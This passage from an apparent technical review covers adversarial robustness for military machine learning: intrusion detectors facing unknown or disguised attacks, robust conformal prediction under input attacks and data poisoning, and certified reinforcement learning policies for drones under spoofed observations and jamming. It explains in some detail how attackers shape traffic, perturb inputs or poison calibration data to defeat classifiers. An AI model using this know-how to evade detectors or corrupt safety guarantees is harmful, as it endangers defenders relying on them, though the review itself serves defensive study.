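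The results for unknown attacks were mixed. The team held out denial-of-service attacks from CICIDS-2017, as Wong and colleagues had done. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the simple scores detected 21% of the unknown packets and the metamodels 14% to 15%, although the paper concludes that metamodels consistently do better. On the Army Cyber Institute's own dataset, ACI-IoT-2023, with a single attack type held out, the best metamodel detected 59% and the simple scores 44% to 46%.

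The 21% and the earlier 89.1% both come from payloads in the same dataset with the same kind of attack missing, and both use the gap between the top two probabilities, but only the later study fixed the false alarm rate. The models also differ, and Tran and colleagues made the test harder by including many misclassified packets among the known ones. Even so, the earlier system would probably have caught far fewer attacks at a 5% false alarm rate.

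A related system, TEX-DEC, did much better. *Neuro-symbolic Integration for Open Set Recognition in Network Intrusion Detection* (Bizzarri, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.99 for unknown attacks. However, the researchers trained the system's second stage on other attacks labelled as novel. When the test attack was password guessing against an FTP server, the training attacks included password guessing against an SSH server with the same tool. This is a useful test of whether a detector can recognise a variation on an attack it has seen, but a defender facing a really new attack would have no such examples to train on.

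### Results from 2026

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) compared unknown attacks with disguised versions of known ones. Four detectors learned to separate attacks from benign flows in a corrected version of CICIDS-2017, with thresholds set for 1% false alarms. They caught at least 99.9% of known attacks. Every detector still caught more than 90% when an attacker altered those attacks to avoid detection, with changes that would at most roughly double a typical feature.

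Zaro then retrained the detectors six times, leaving out a different family of attacks each time. On average, a random forest caught 76.2% of flows from the missing family. XGBoost, the type of decision-tree model that ODXU uses, caught 40.2%, and two neural networks caught 25.8% and 22.8%. Neither detectors trained only on benign traffic nor a classifier that rejected low-confidence answers closed the gap. A second dataset, from 2018, showed a similar pattern.

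A vendor who shows that a detector withstands disguised attacks has shown little about how well it detects new ones, because a disguised attack closely resembles the original, while a new family of attacks may be very different from any known one.

### Traffic that still has to work

An attacker who changes network traffic faces constraints that don't apply to changing the pixels of an image. The average packet size in a flow has to lie between the smallest and the largest, packet counts have to be whole numbers, and the attack still has to work. A flood that slows to the pace of ordinary browsing may no longer overwhelm its target. The attacker also controls only one side of the exchange, so Zaro allowed changes to 42 features, such as the size and timing of the attacker's own packets, but not to the server's replies.

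In other respects, a network attacker has an easier task than a jammer, because a network delivers bytes exactly as they were sent, while a radio channel distorts a carefully computed waveform. If the protocol allows it, the attacker could pad a payload with bytes copied from ordinary traffic.

None of the tests by Wong, Talpini, Tran or Bizzarri and their colleagues included an attacker who shaped traffic to make the classifier more certain. Zaro's attackers come closest. One repeatedly queried the detector and kept any change that lowered the attack score, which makes the detector more confident that the traffic is benign. But Zaro applied these changes only to known attacks. An attacker with a new technique might not need them, since three of the four detectors missed most flows from unfamiliar attack families. Against Wong and colleagues' system, an adaptive attacker would try to make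 a packet's scores match those of benign traffic and no other class, but nobody has tested how hard that is.

One defence is to ignore every feature the attacker can influence. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, did this with language models trained to classify flows. Li had to remove both the features an attacker controls directly and those calculated from them, such as averages and rates. After that, none of 180 attempts by an attacker who could query the model's score changed the model's input. The defence lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points.

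### Changing traffic and the queue of alerts

Normal traffic changes as people install software, add devices or take on new tasks, so a threshold set last month may no longer be suitable. Zaro measured a mild version of this effect by training on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and testing on the rest. Although the recordings cover only five days, the false alarm rate rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. The random forest's detection rate for unfamiliar attacks fell from 76.2% to 69.6%.

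A change of network is a bigger problem. Bizzarri and colleagues also tested TEX-DEC on UNSW-NB15, a dataset from a different network, and counted all of its traffic as novel. The system separated this traffic from familiar traffic with an AUROC of 0.99, which they present as a success. But UNSW-NB15 contains normal traffic as well as attacks, so an operator who moved the system to a new network could expect it to flag ordinary activity. A software update on the same network can also look as unfamiliar as an attack.

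Analysts have limited time to sort out the difference. Suppose a network carries a million benign flows a day. A false alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alerts. An analyst who spends five minutes on each can review 96 in an eight-hour shift, so the network would need about 104 analysts. A rise to 1.6% adds another 6,000 alerts. Grouping related alerts would reduce the work, but if each alert needed a separate check, a team that can review 500 a day would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05%. None of these studies reports a detection rate at that false alarm rate. As with the radar alarm, most alerts are false because real attacks are rare.

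Uncertainty estimates can also save analysts work by helping them choose which traffic to label for retraining. In Talpini and colleagues' experiments, a Bayesian network needed only about 11% of the training data to match its full performance when labels were added where its epistemic uncertainty was highest. An ordinary network needed about 35%. The random forest needed about 10%, but choosing flows at random worked just as well for it. Regular retraining would help a detector keep up with changing traffic, but it also gives an attacker a chance to poison the training data.

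### Networks on vehicles, ships and aircraft

The datasets are a poor guide to military platforms. *A Synergistic Approach in Network Intrusion Detection by Neurosymbolic AI* (2024), a review by the team behind TEX-DEC, notes that even datasets that researchers call real-world often come from simulated conditions. Attacks are also far too common in some datasets, making up 64% of the flows in the data that Talpini and colleagues used. Zaro found errors even in a corrected version of CICIDS-2017 and had to discard 18% of the flows, which were either duplicates or identical flows with different labels.

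Many vehicles and aircraft also use internal networks that work differently from the office and device networks in these collections. Messages on the CAN bus, which is common in road vehicles, carry no sender's address. A central controller on the MIL-STD-1553 bus, used in many military aircraft, decides which device transmits and when. Most flow features have no direct equivalent on such networks. Their regular message timing may make unusual messages easier to spot, but these studies don't test that.

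Adapting a detector to a new platform takes labelled examples. When Tran and colleagues transferred ODXU from CICIDS-2017 to ACI-IoT-2023, it needed about 16,000 labelled training samples from the new network to outperform ordinary neural networks. A ship's crew could quickly record that much benign traffic, but someone would have to stage attacks on the ship's systems to produce the attack examples. The ship may also have no specialist aboard to review alerts, and an enemy could jam the satellite link that would carry the alerts to analysts ashore.

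## Conformal prediction: guaranteed coverage under bounded attack

Conformal prediction makes a classifier output a set of labels, such as "tank or truck", and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability. Users therefore know in advance roughly how often it will be wrong, which would help a ship's crew with nobody aboard to check alerts. The method works with any model and needs no retraining, but it assumes that the data used to set it up resemble the data it is later used on, and an enemy can make that untrue. Researchers have developed robust versions that keep the guarantee under any attack up to a stated size.

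### A threshold from 99 examples

Split conformal prediction, the usual version, sets aside a calibration set of labelled examples that the model did not train on. It gives each example a conformity score, which is higher when the label fits the input better. The simplest score is the probability that the model gives to the label.

Suppose there are 99 calibration examples and the engineer accepts an error rate of 10%. The engineer scores the true label of each example and takes the 10th smallest score as the threshold. In general, with n examples and an error rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. For each new input, the system scores every label and puts those at or above the threshold in the prediction set. If the threshold is 15% and the model gives 60% to tank, 30% to truck and 10% to car, the set is "tank or truck".

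The true label of the new input also has a score, which is unknown, so together with the 99 calibration scores there are 100. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places from smallest to largest. The set misses the true label only if the new score is below the 10th smallest calibration score, which puts it in one of the lowest ten places. The chance of that is 10 in 100, so the set contains the true label 90% of the time, a percentage called the coverage.

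The proof doesn't require a good model, though better models produce smaller sets. If a model scored ten labels at random, its sets would still have 90% coverage but would contain nine labels on average.

The 90% is also an average over calibration sets and over inputs. With only 99 calibration examples, the long-run coverage of a given threshold will usually lie between 83% and 95%. If missile launchers make up a tenth of the targets, a system could cover 95% of the other vehicles and only 45% of the launchers and still meet the guarantee.

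### How an enemy breaks exchangeability

An attacker who lowers the true label's score pushes it towards the bottom of the ranking, so the 100 places are no longer equally likely. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) attacked an ordinary classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, and very small changes to the photographs reduced its coverage to nearly zero.

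Jamming can have the same effect if the calibration signals were clean, because noise tends to spread the model's probability over more labels. Moving to a new theatre of operations can also have this effect, even without an attack. One of Shaya's radar networks lost most of its accuracy in unfamiliar scenes, and a threshold calibrated on the old scenes would probably have failed there.

Calibrating on data from the new conditions restores the guarantee. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* that calibration and test data remain exchangeable if the same process disturbs both. But the defender then needs labelled examples of the enemy's next attack, and the enemy can change methods after calibration.

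### Limiting an attack with random noise

Robust methods protect against every change an enemy could make to the input, up to a chosen size. Most measure size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input's numbers. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.25 to a small CIFAR-10 photograph could alter every number by just over one grey level, or a single number by a quarter of its full range.

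Gendler and colleagues (2022) introduced the problem and the first method for solving it, which uses randomised smoothing. The system adds random noise to the input, computes the score, repeats this many times and averages the results. If an attack is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the original and the attacked input largely overlap. Their average scores therefore can't differ much, however erratic the network is. For scores between 0 and 1, an attack can raise a smoothed score of p to at most

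Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

where r is the size of the attack, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a smoothed score of 0.70, noise of 0.5 and an attack of size 0.25, Φ⁻¹(0.70) is 0.52 and r/σ is 0.5. The sum is 1.02, and Φ(1.02) is about 0.85.

The system receives only the attacked input, and the attack may have lowered the true label's score. The system therefore gives each label an upper bound, which is the highest score the label could have had before the attack. If the threshold is 0.80, a label with a smoothed score of 0.70 would normally be excluded, but an upper bound of 0.85 puts it in the set. The true label's upper bound is never below its original score, so the set contains the true label at least as often as the ordinary set would have without an attack.

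The table shows how quickly the bound rises when the noise is 0.5.

| Smoothed score | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 | Attack of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

At an attack size of 1.0, a label with a score of 0.05 could have scored as high as 0.64 before the attack, so few labels can be ruled out. Stronger noise lowers the bounds, because they depend on r and σ only through the ratio r/σ, but it also makes the input harder for the network to recognise.

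### Reducing the number of noisy copies

Nobody can compute the smoothed score exactly, so Gendler and colleagues estimated it from a limited number of noisy copies. They did not correct for the error in that estimate, so their guarantee holds only as the number of copies approaches infinity. According to Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, Yan and colleagues (2024) later showed that adding the correction made the prediction sets include every label. Yan and colleagues then made the sets smaller by changing the score. CAS, another 2024 method, used the whole distribution of noisy scores instead of just the average. All these methods relied on around 10,000 noisy copies of each input.

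Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced the number of noisy copies needed by recording only whether each copy's score reaches a set level, yes or no. During calibration, their method finds a level that at least 60% of an example's noisy copies reach, for enough of the examples to give the desired coverage. It then calculates how far an attack could lower that share. With noise of 0.5, an attack of size 0.25 could lower it to 40%, so a label enters the set if at least 40% of its noisy copies reach the level. This takes one calculation for the whole system, whereas the earlier methods had to calculate a bound for every calibration example or every test input. Counting yeses also allows a tighter correction for sampling error than averaging scores does.

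On CIFAR-10, about 150 copies were enough, while CAS needed about 2,000. The difference was larger on ImageNet. With 2,000 copies and a 90% target, CAS put all 1,000 labels in every set, so the researchers had to lower the target to 85% to compare the methods.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduced the number of noisy samples needed per input to one. Their method adds noise once to each calibration example and each new input, then runs ordinary conformal prediction with a higher coverage target. To guarantee 90% coverage against an attack of size 0.25 with noise of 0.5, it calibrates for 96.3%, because by the smoothing formula such an attack can lower coverage from 96.3% to no less than 90%.

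The next table gives the average number of labels in the sets for a guaranteed coverage of 90%. CIFAR-10 has ten labels in total.

| Attack size | CIFAR-10, noise 0.25 | CIFAR-10, noise 0.5 | ImageNet | ImageNet sets with five labels or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 14 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 34 | 29% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 5.3 | 98 | 16% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 10 | 275 | 6% |
| 1.00 | – | – | 1,000 | 0% |

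The weaker noise gives smaller prediction sets against the smallest attacks but fails much sooner as attacks grow. The sudden jumps to ten labels probably come from the size of the calibration set, which had only about 205 of the 2,048 images. At an attack size of 0.75 and noise of 0.5, the method has to calibrate for 99.7% coverage, which takes at least 370 examples. With fewer, no score is low enough to serve as the threshold, so the prediction set includes every label. A larger calibration set would have helped, though the prediction sets would still have been large.

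The single-sample method is much faster than the binary method. With it, a large network processed 5,000 ImageNet images in 2 minutes 46 seconds on one Nvidia H100 processor. The binary method took almost six hours to produce sets of similar size, using 128 copies of each image. When time allows, more copies are better because they can produce smaller sets. On CIFAR-10, with noise of 0.5 and an attack size of 0.75, the binary method with 200 copies gave sets of about 5.4 labels, while the single-sample method gave all ten.

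Relying on one noisy copy also weakens the guarantee. The older methods ensure that if the prediction set for the original input contains the true label, so does the set for the attacked input. The single-sample method ensures only that coverage is high enough on average over the random noise. As Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker can break the coverage if the noise is fixed. A military system would therefore have to draw fresh noise after each input arrived, from a generator that the enemy couldn't predict. The same image can produce a small set on one run and a large one on the next, which may confuse an operator.

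The same approach can control other kinds of error. On street scenes, Zargarbashi and colleagues had a network mark every pixel that might belong to a car, with the aim of missing no more than 15% of car pixels on average. Cars filled 5.4% of the picture. The ordinary method marked 8.3% of it, and the version robust to attacks of size 0.06 marked 11.0%. Pedestrians were harder. They filled 1.6% of the picture, but the ordinary method marked 18.9% of it and the robust version marked 25.2%. The car result would usefully narrow an analyst's search for vehicles in a wide image, but the pedestrian result would leave a quarter of the picture to search.

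### Networks whose output changes slowly

Smoothing works with any network because it treats the network as a black box. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) instead constrains the network to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than its input does. An attack of size r can then change a label's score by at most L × r, where L depends on how steeply the score responds to the network's output. If L is 2.5 and the attack has a size of 0.02, no score can change by more than 0.05, so the engineer lowers the threshold by 0.05. The calculation involves no random noise or sampling error, and takes hardly any longer than ordinary conformal prediction.

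On ImageNet, with an attack size of 0.02 and a 90% target, the Lipschitz method gave sets of 111 labels on average, with 97.4% coverage, and took 0.012 seconds per image. CAS took 7.9 seconds and returned all 1,000 labels, but it is a weak baseline on ImageNet, as Zargarbashi and Bojchevski had also found. The single-sample method did much better against a larger attack, with 14 labels at a size of 0.06, assuming that both papers scale pixels in the same way. The networks differ, however, and may explain as much of the gap as the conformal methods do. Zargarbashi and colleagues also report smaller sets than the Lipschitz method on CIFAR-10, although they used a large pretrained network.

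| Method | Network runs per input | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gendler and colleagues | about 10,000 | no correction for sampling error |
| Zargarbashi and Bojchevski | about 150 on CIFAR-10 | still slow for large networks |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues | 1 | guarantee averages over the noise |
| Massena and colleagues | 1 | needs a specially built network |

Massena and colleagues also asked how much coverage an ordinary, unenlarged conformal set keeps under attack. Gendler and colleagues had offered a theorem on this, but Massena and colleagues found a mistake in it that the CAS paper had repeated. The error resembles overfitting, and the corrected method avoids it by using labelled examples separate from the calibration set. For each attack size, it counts how many of these examples would keep their true label in the conformal set under the worst possible change, then allows for sampling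 error. This gives a curve of minimum coverage, guaranteed for all attack sizes at once.

### Calibrating and training on attacked data

Other researchers give up the worst-case guarantee and prepare for attacks they can simulate. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, November 2025), the defender attacks the calibration images before setting the threshold. This lowers the images' scores and therefore the threshold, so more labels enter each set. The theory predicts that coverage rises with the strength of the attack used in calibration and falls with the strength of the enemy's attack. A defender who doesn't know how strong the enemy's attack will be can choose a calibration strength that keeps coverage within a tolerance, such as 88% to 92%, over a range of possible attacks.

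Qian and Xing tested this with a one-step attack that could change each pixel by a set number of grey levels. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for a transformer network, with a calibration strength of eight grey levels and a 90% coverage target. The rows differ in the strength of the attack used to train the network.

| Strength in training | Coverage, test attack of 2 | Coverage, test attack of 8 | Coverage, test attack of 14 | Labels per set, test attack of 8 |
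|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 8.0 |
| 4 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.4 |
| 8 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.7 |
| 12 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1 |
| 16 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.5 |

The first two rows follow the theory. Training on attacked images also makes the sets much smaller, as Qian and Xing expected. In the last two rows the pattern reverses, and coverage falls to about 70% against the weakest attack. Tests run only at the expected strength or above would not have revealed this drop. One possible cause is that the one-step attack uses the true label to compute its changes, and a network trained heavily on such images may learn to infer the label from those changes. Sets of 1.1 labels under a strong attack would then reflect a clue that a different attacker wouldn't leave.

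Qian and Xing also report that Gendler and colleagues' method lost its coverage in a preliminary trial on CIFAR-100, against changes of eight grey levels. This doesn't contradict the method's guarantee, because changing every number in such an image by eight grey levels is an attack of size 1.7, far larger than the sizes for which smoothing gives useful sets.

An enemy may prefer a kind of underconfidence attack that makes the sets too large to use. Bao and colleagues designed one that raises the scores of wrong labels relative to the true one, so more of them enter the set. The attacker needs to know the true label but not the defender's threshold or target coverage. Bao and colleagues defend against this attack by training the network on images altered this way. They use part of each training batch to set a threshold and the rest to shrink the sets.

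With changes of up to eight grey levels on CIFAR-10, the new attack produced sets averaging 4.0 labels on the best existing defence and 3.1 on the new one, which averaged 1.2 on clean images. The advantage under attack almost disappeared on CIFAR-100, where the sets averaged 32.3 and 32.1 labels. Coverage stayed close to 90% throughout because the researchers applied the same attack to the calibration and test images. The experiment therefore measured how large the sets become when the defender has calibrated for the right attack, but not what happens to coverage when the enemy uses a different one.

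### Poisoned training and calibration data

The guarantees described so far assume that the attacker changes only new inputs. An attacker who can insert examples into the training data may corrupt the scores, and one who can alter the calibration data can move the threshold.

To defend against data poisoning, Scholten and Günnemann (*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, 2025) split the data into parts, train a separate model on each part and combine the models' predictions. Qian and Xing describe the method as provably robust to both poisoning and attacks on new inputs.

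Splitting the training data limits how far an attacker's inserted examples can move the scores. Suppose the defender divides the data into 100 parts, trains a model on each, and averages the models' scores. If the attacker inserts five examples, they can affect at most five models, provided that the insertions don't change which part the other examples go to. With scores between 0 and 1, the average can then move by at most 0.05, and the defender can lower the threshold to allow for it. However, each model learns from only a hundredth of the data. In the Bayesian radar study, that would have been about 27 images in total for ten types of vehicle.

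The ranking argument gives a similar limit for calibration data. If an attacker replaces the five lowest-scoring of the 99 examples with high-scoring ones, the new 10th smallest score is the old 15th, and coverage falls from 90% to 85%. A defender who expects up to five replacements can use the 5th smallest score instead. Coverage is then at least 90% if the attack happens and 95% if it doesn't. Neither calculation helps against a supplier who provides the whole dataset or tampers with the finished model, because both depend on a limit on the number of bad examples.

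### When a large set is useful

People can make good use of short prediction sets. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski cite an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues (2024) in which prediction sets made people's decisions faster and more accurate. A set of all 1,000 ImageNet labels would always include the correct one, but it would be useless. A set of 34 rules out most labels, but an operator still can't act on it without further information.

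Average set size can be misleading too. Zargarbashi and colleagues compare two systems. One gives a single label half the time and all 1,000 labels otherwise, and the other always gives 100 labels. The first has a much larger average but is far more useful, since half the time it narrows the options to one. The researchers therefore also report the share of short sets, which in their ImageNet test fell from 43% to 6% as the attack size rose from 0.06 to 0.75.

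For a weapon crew, which labels the set contains matters more than how many. "Tank or armoured personnel carrier" may be enough to act on, while "tank or ambulance" is a reason to stop. A rule against firing whenever the set includes a protected vehicle would make good use of the guarantee. But the guarantee averages over all targets, so the crew would need separate calibration on ambulances to know how often the set includes "ambulance" when the target is one. And if robust sets usually contain four of ten labels, "ambulance" will often be included even when the target is something else.

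The certified sizes are also small compared with what an enemy can do to a radar target. A metal reflector that brightens ten pixels by half of their full range makes a change of size 1.6, while in the ImageNet test the prediction sets already contained every label at size 1.0. A method that limited the number of altered pixels might suit reflectors better. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski show that their approach can handle a cap on the number of entries an attacker may switch on or off in binary data. Li's conformal intrusion detector avoided the problem of size by ignoring every feature that an attacker could influence.

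### A jammer of unknown power

The robust methods described here were tested on photographs and, in one case, a network of linked documents, so their value for radio signals has to be estimated. A modulation classifier typically reads 128 samples, or 256 numbers. Smoothing adds noise to all 256, while an attacker can put all the available power into the most damaging combination of changes. If the attack size is half the noise level, as in the example with 0.25 and 0.5, the smoothing noise has 4 × 256, or 1,024, times the power of the attack. Even if the defender adds noise as strong as the signal, the guarantee covers only attacks with up to about a thousandth of the signal's power.

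The attacks that Sadeghi and Larsson described as almost imperceptible were about as strong as the background noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, an attack as strong as the noise has a tenth of the signal's power, a hundred times what the guarantee covers. Covering these attacks would require smoothing noise about a hundred times stronger than the signal, and modulation classifiers do little better than guess at that noise level.

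The defender also has to bound the attack size in advance, but the enemy decides how much power to transmit and from where. In open terrain, halving the distance to the receiver quadruples the power that arrives, which doubles the size of the attack. A jammer can therefore exceed the bound by driving closer.

A worst-case bound is too pessimistic for ordinary broadband jamming. Random noise may be far larger than any certified size and still do only moderate harm, because little of it points in the most damaging direction. Ghosh and colleagues (2023) offer a guarantee that suits this kind of jamming better because it averages over the possible perturbations instead of assuming the worst one. An engineer could also record calibration signals at several noise levels and have the receiver select the threshold for the level it measures. The ordinary 90% guarantee would then hold at each level,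 as long as the real jammer's noise resembled the recordings. It would fail against an enemy who shaped the noise to fool the classifier, because a power measurement can't detect the shaping.

The coverage curve from Massena and colleagues deals with unknown power more directly, because it requires no assumption about the size of the attack. Before a mission, engineers could use it to calculate how strong a carefully aimed signal must be to push guaranteed coverage below, say, 70%. They would first need a modulation classifier with a known Lipschitz bound. The curve may drop quickly, because it too allows for the worst possible change at every attack size.

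## Decision models: choosing actions from corrupted observations

A classifier can output two possible labels and leave the choice to someone else, but a model that steers a drone has to pick a heading several times a second, and holding course is also a choice. If an enemy corrupts the model's observations, the drone may fly somewhere it shouldn't, and its new position affects what the model observes next.

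A policy is a model that chooses actions. Engineers often train one by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives numerical rewards. A common design, the deep Q-network, estimates a value for each action:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here s is the state, such as the positions and speeds of nearby objects, a is the action, and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The factor γ is slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count less. The policy takes the action with the highest value. If spoofing shifts an obstacle's reported position by a metre, the network calculates each action's value for the wrong state, and the error can't be detected from those values alone.

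### Keeping clear of unfamiliar obstacles

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018), Lütjens, Everett and How made a simulated vehicle more cautious when its networks' predictions differed. The work, done at MIT and funded by Ford, was civilian, and the obstacles represented pedestrians.

The vehicle chooses among 11 headings. Five networks, each trained on a different random sample of past runs, estimate the probability of a collision on each heading. Each network runs 20 times with dropout switched on, which gives 100 estimates per heading and takes 32 milliseconds in total. The vehicle then takes the heading with the lowest cost:

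cost = 200 × variance of the estimates + 25 × their mean + 2 × time to the goal

Suppose the direct route takes 5 seconds, with a mean collision probability of 10% and a variance of 0.04. Its cost is 10 + 2.5 + 8, or 20.5. A detour takes 7 seconds, with a mean of 12% and a variance of 0.0025, and its cost is 14 + 3 + 0.5, or 17.5. The vehicle takes the detour only because of the variance term, since the direct route is faster and has a lower mean collision probability.

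The team trained the networks with an obstacle that steered to avoid collisions, then altered the observations and compared the vehicle with one that ignored variance. The table gives the variance summed over the 11 headings.

| Change to the observations | Summed variance | Collisions, compared with ignoring variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | similar |
| Random noise | 0.82 | fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | fewer |
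| One in five observations missing | 1.93 | similar |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | fewer |

Uncertainty rose in every altered test, but in one of the four, using it didn't reduce collisions. The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so the sum of the variances can't exceed about 2.75. With the position hidden, the estimates were therefore close to maximum disagreement on nearly every heading, which made it hard to tell a safe heading from a dangerous one. The two vehicles being compared also differed in training as well as in how they chose a heading. Early in training, the team rewarded variance in one vehicle instead of penalising it, to make the vehicle explore, but didn't give the other vehicle this help.

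In a further test, the obstacle no longer tried to avoid the vehicle, but the uncertainty did not rise significantly. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that this behaviour may have been familiar to the networks, because cooperative obstacles also travel in straight lines when they are far away, and that dropout may have been overconfident. Whatever the cause, this is the most worrying result for military use, because an enemy vehicle that moves normally until it turns to ram might not look unusual until too late.

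### The lowest value an action could have

A later method by the same researchers, described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019), assumes that every observation may be wrong by up to a stated amount, ε, so it doesn't depend on the networks recognising unfamiliar inputs. For each action, the policy finds the lowest value possible for any true state within ε of the observation, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest.

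Suppose a drone's network uses an obstacle's observed position to estimate a value of 5 for flying straight and 4 for turning. Within the possible error in that position, flying straight could be worth as little as 1 and turning as little as 3. An ordinary policy flies straight, while the robust policy turns because turning has the better worst case. If the observation was correct, turning gives up 1 in value. If the obstacle is really where flying straight is worth 1, turning gains at least 2.

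The policy can't check every possible state, so it computes a lower bound by passing ranges of values through the network. The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, whose response bends at zero. If a unit's input could lie anywhere between −1 and 3, the method replaces the bend with two straight lines, one below the true output and one above it. The lower line has a slope of 3/4, so at an input of −1 it gives −0.75 instead of the true 0. The resulting bound is safe but somewhat pessimistic. Once every bend is gone, the lower bound is a simple sum:

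lowest value = c + Σ Aᵢsᵢ − Σ εᵢ|Aᵢ|

where sᵢ are the observed inputs, and c and Aᵢ come from the network's weights. Each input has its own εᵢ, so an engineer can allow for an error in the obstacle's position and none in the drone's own goal.

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) extended the method and added a certificate. For example, if no action could be worth more than 6 anywhere in the range, and the chosen action is worth at least 3, the choice is at most 3 worse than the best action for the true state. The certificate holds for any attack within the limit, including an adaptive one. But it measures the loss using the network's own value estimates, so if training left those inaccurate, a certified action can still end in a crash.

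### What caution cost

In the collision tests, an attacker shifted the reported position of the other agent by up to 0.23 metres. Collisions became less frequent as ε increased. The average reward rose until ε reached about 0.1 metres, but fell sharply beyond about 0.2. At 2 metres, the vehicle moved away from the obstacle and never reached its goal. With a range that large, every heading might lead to a collision, and some of the positions considered were far from anything in the training data.

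How much this caution lowers the average score depends on the reward, which was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. A vehicle that arrives in 80% of runs and crashes in the rest averages 0.75, which beats one that never crashes but arrives in only 70%. If the reward for a crash were −5, the first would average −0.2 and the second would still average 0.70. A crew that cares more about losing the vehicle than about arriving late would therefore choose a larger ε than the one that scored best in these experiments.

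The loss was smaller in a standard test in which a cart balances a pole for up to 200 steps. An attack on the observations cut the average from 200 steps to 105, and the robust policy with ε set to 0.1 restored it to 200. In the 2019 version, random noise cut the average from 199 to 141, and the robust policy raised it only to 180. On the video game Pong, the attacker moved the ball's image by up to seven pixels, and the best ε was close to the size of the attack.

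The defender therefore has to guess the size of the attack, as with certified prediction sets. If the error is ordinary sensor noise, Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard deviations, which covers 95% of errors in a single measurement. For two independent coordinates, both errors fall within that range only about 91% of the time.

The attack in these experiments pushed the vehicle towards the worst action, assuming that it followed the ordinary policy. An adaptive attacker could instead look for an observation that makes every route seem dangerous, so that the drone stops or flees. The certificate doesn't rule out this kind of underconfidence attack, because fleeing may be the best choice the policy can guarantee.

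The 2020 paper also tested the vehicle against the enemy that tries to ram it. Allowing for error in the enemy's position made the vehicle keep a greater distance, which reduced collisions even though its observations were accurate. Reward improved less than in the tests with false positions.

Computing the bounds raised the time per decision from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds on a desktop processor. For small ε, a slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action more than 99% of the time. However, the networks had only two layers of 64 units.

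### Robust policies since 2020

The certified method considers one false observation at a time. The value of turning assumes that the policy will act well afterwards, but an enemy who corrupts one observation will probably corrupt the next.

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) accounts for a continuing attack during training. For each state, the training program computes the highest and lowest value of every action. An attacker might be able to cause any action whose highest value exceeds the lowest values of all the others. In the drone example, suppose flying straight could be worth between 1 and 6, and turning between 3 and 5. The ranges overlap, so the attacker might cause either action. The program assumes that the worse one happens at every step, and trains a second network to estimate the total reward on that assumption. The policy can then learn to avoid places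 where a single wrong action would be disastrous.

Other researchers train policies on attacked observations or penalise them for changing their actions when an observation changes slightly. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reviews this work, including a 2022 method that uses randomised smoothing to obtain guarantees. It also describes the theoretical obstacle that a policy optimal in every state may not exist when an enemy can alter observations. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends certification to policies that give extra weight to bad outcomes.

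The 2025 review also mentions recent work that uses beliefs, meaning probabilities for the possible true states, to balance performance against robustness. This could reduce the performance lost to caution. Suppose flying straight is worth 5 if the observation is right and 1 if it is badly wrong, while turning is worth 4 and 3 in the same two cases. Turning has the higher average only if the chance of a badly wrong observation is above one in three, but a worst-case policy turns even if that chance is one in a thousand. However, an enemy can manipulate the probability that a belief-based policy relies on, and the worst-case policy doesn't use it.

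### Policies that evade jamming

Researchers have used reinforcement learning against jamming, usually to choose a frequency, power level or flight path. The survey *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (2025) describes it as particularly prominent among learning methods in this field. Many designs are ordinary deep Q-networks. For example, *Turning Threat into Opportunity* (2025) uses one to replace a rule that always takes the best immediate option.

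Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion*, combine jamming recognition with waveform selection. A classifier identifies which of three kinds of jamming a radar faces: noise on the radar's frequency, a single false target or a cluster of false targets. A deep Q-network then selects the next waveform using this result and measurements from a second, receive-only radar. If the classifier misidentifies the jamming, the network may choose a waveform suited to a different kind.

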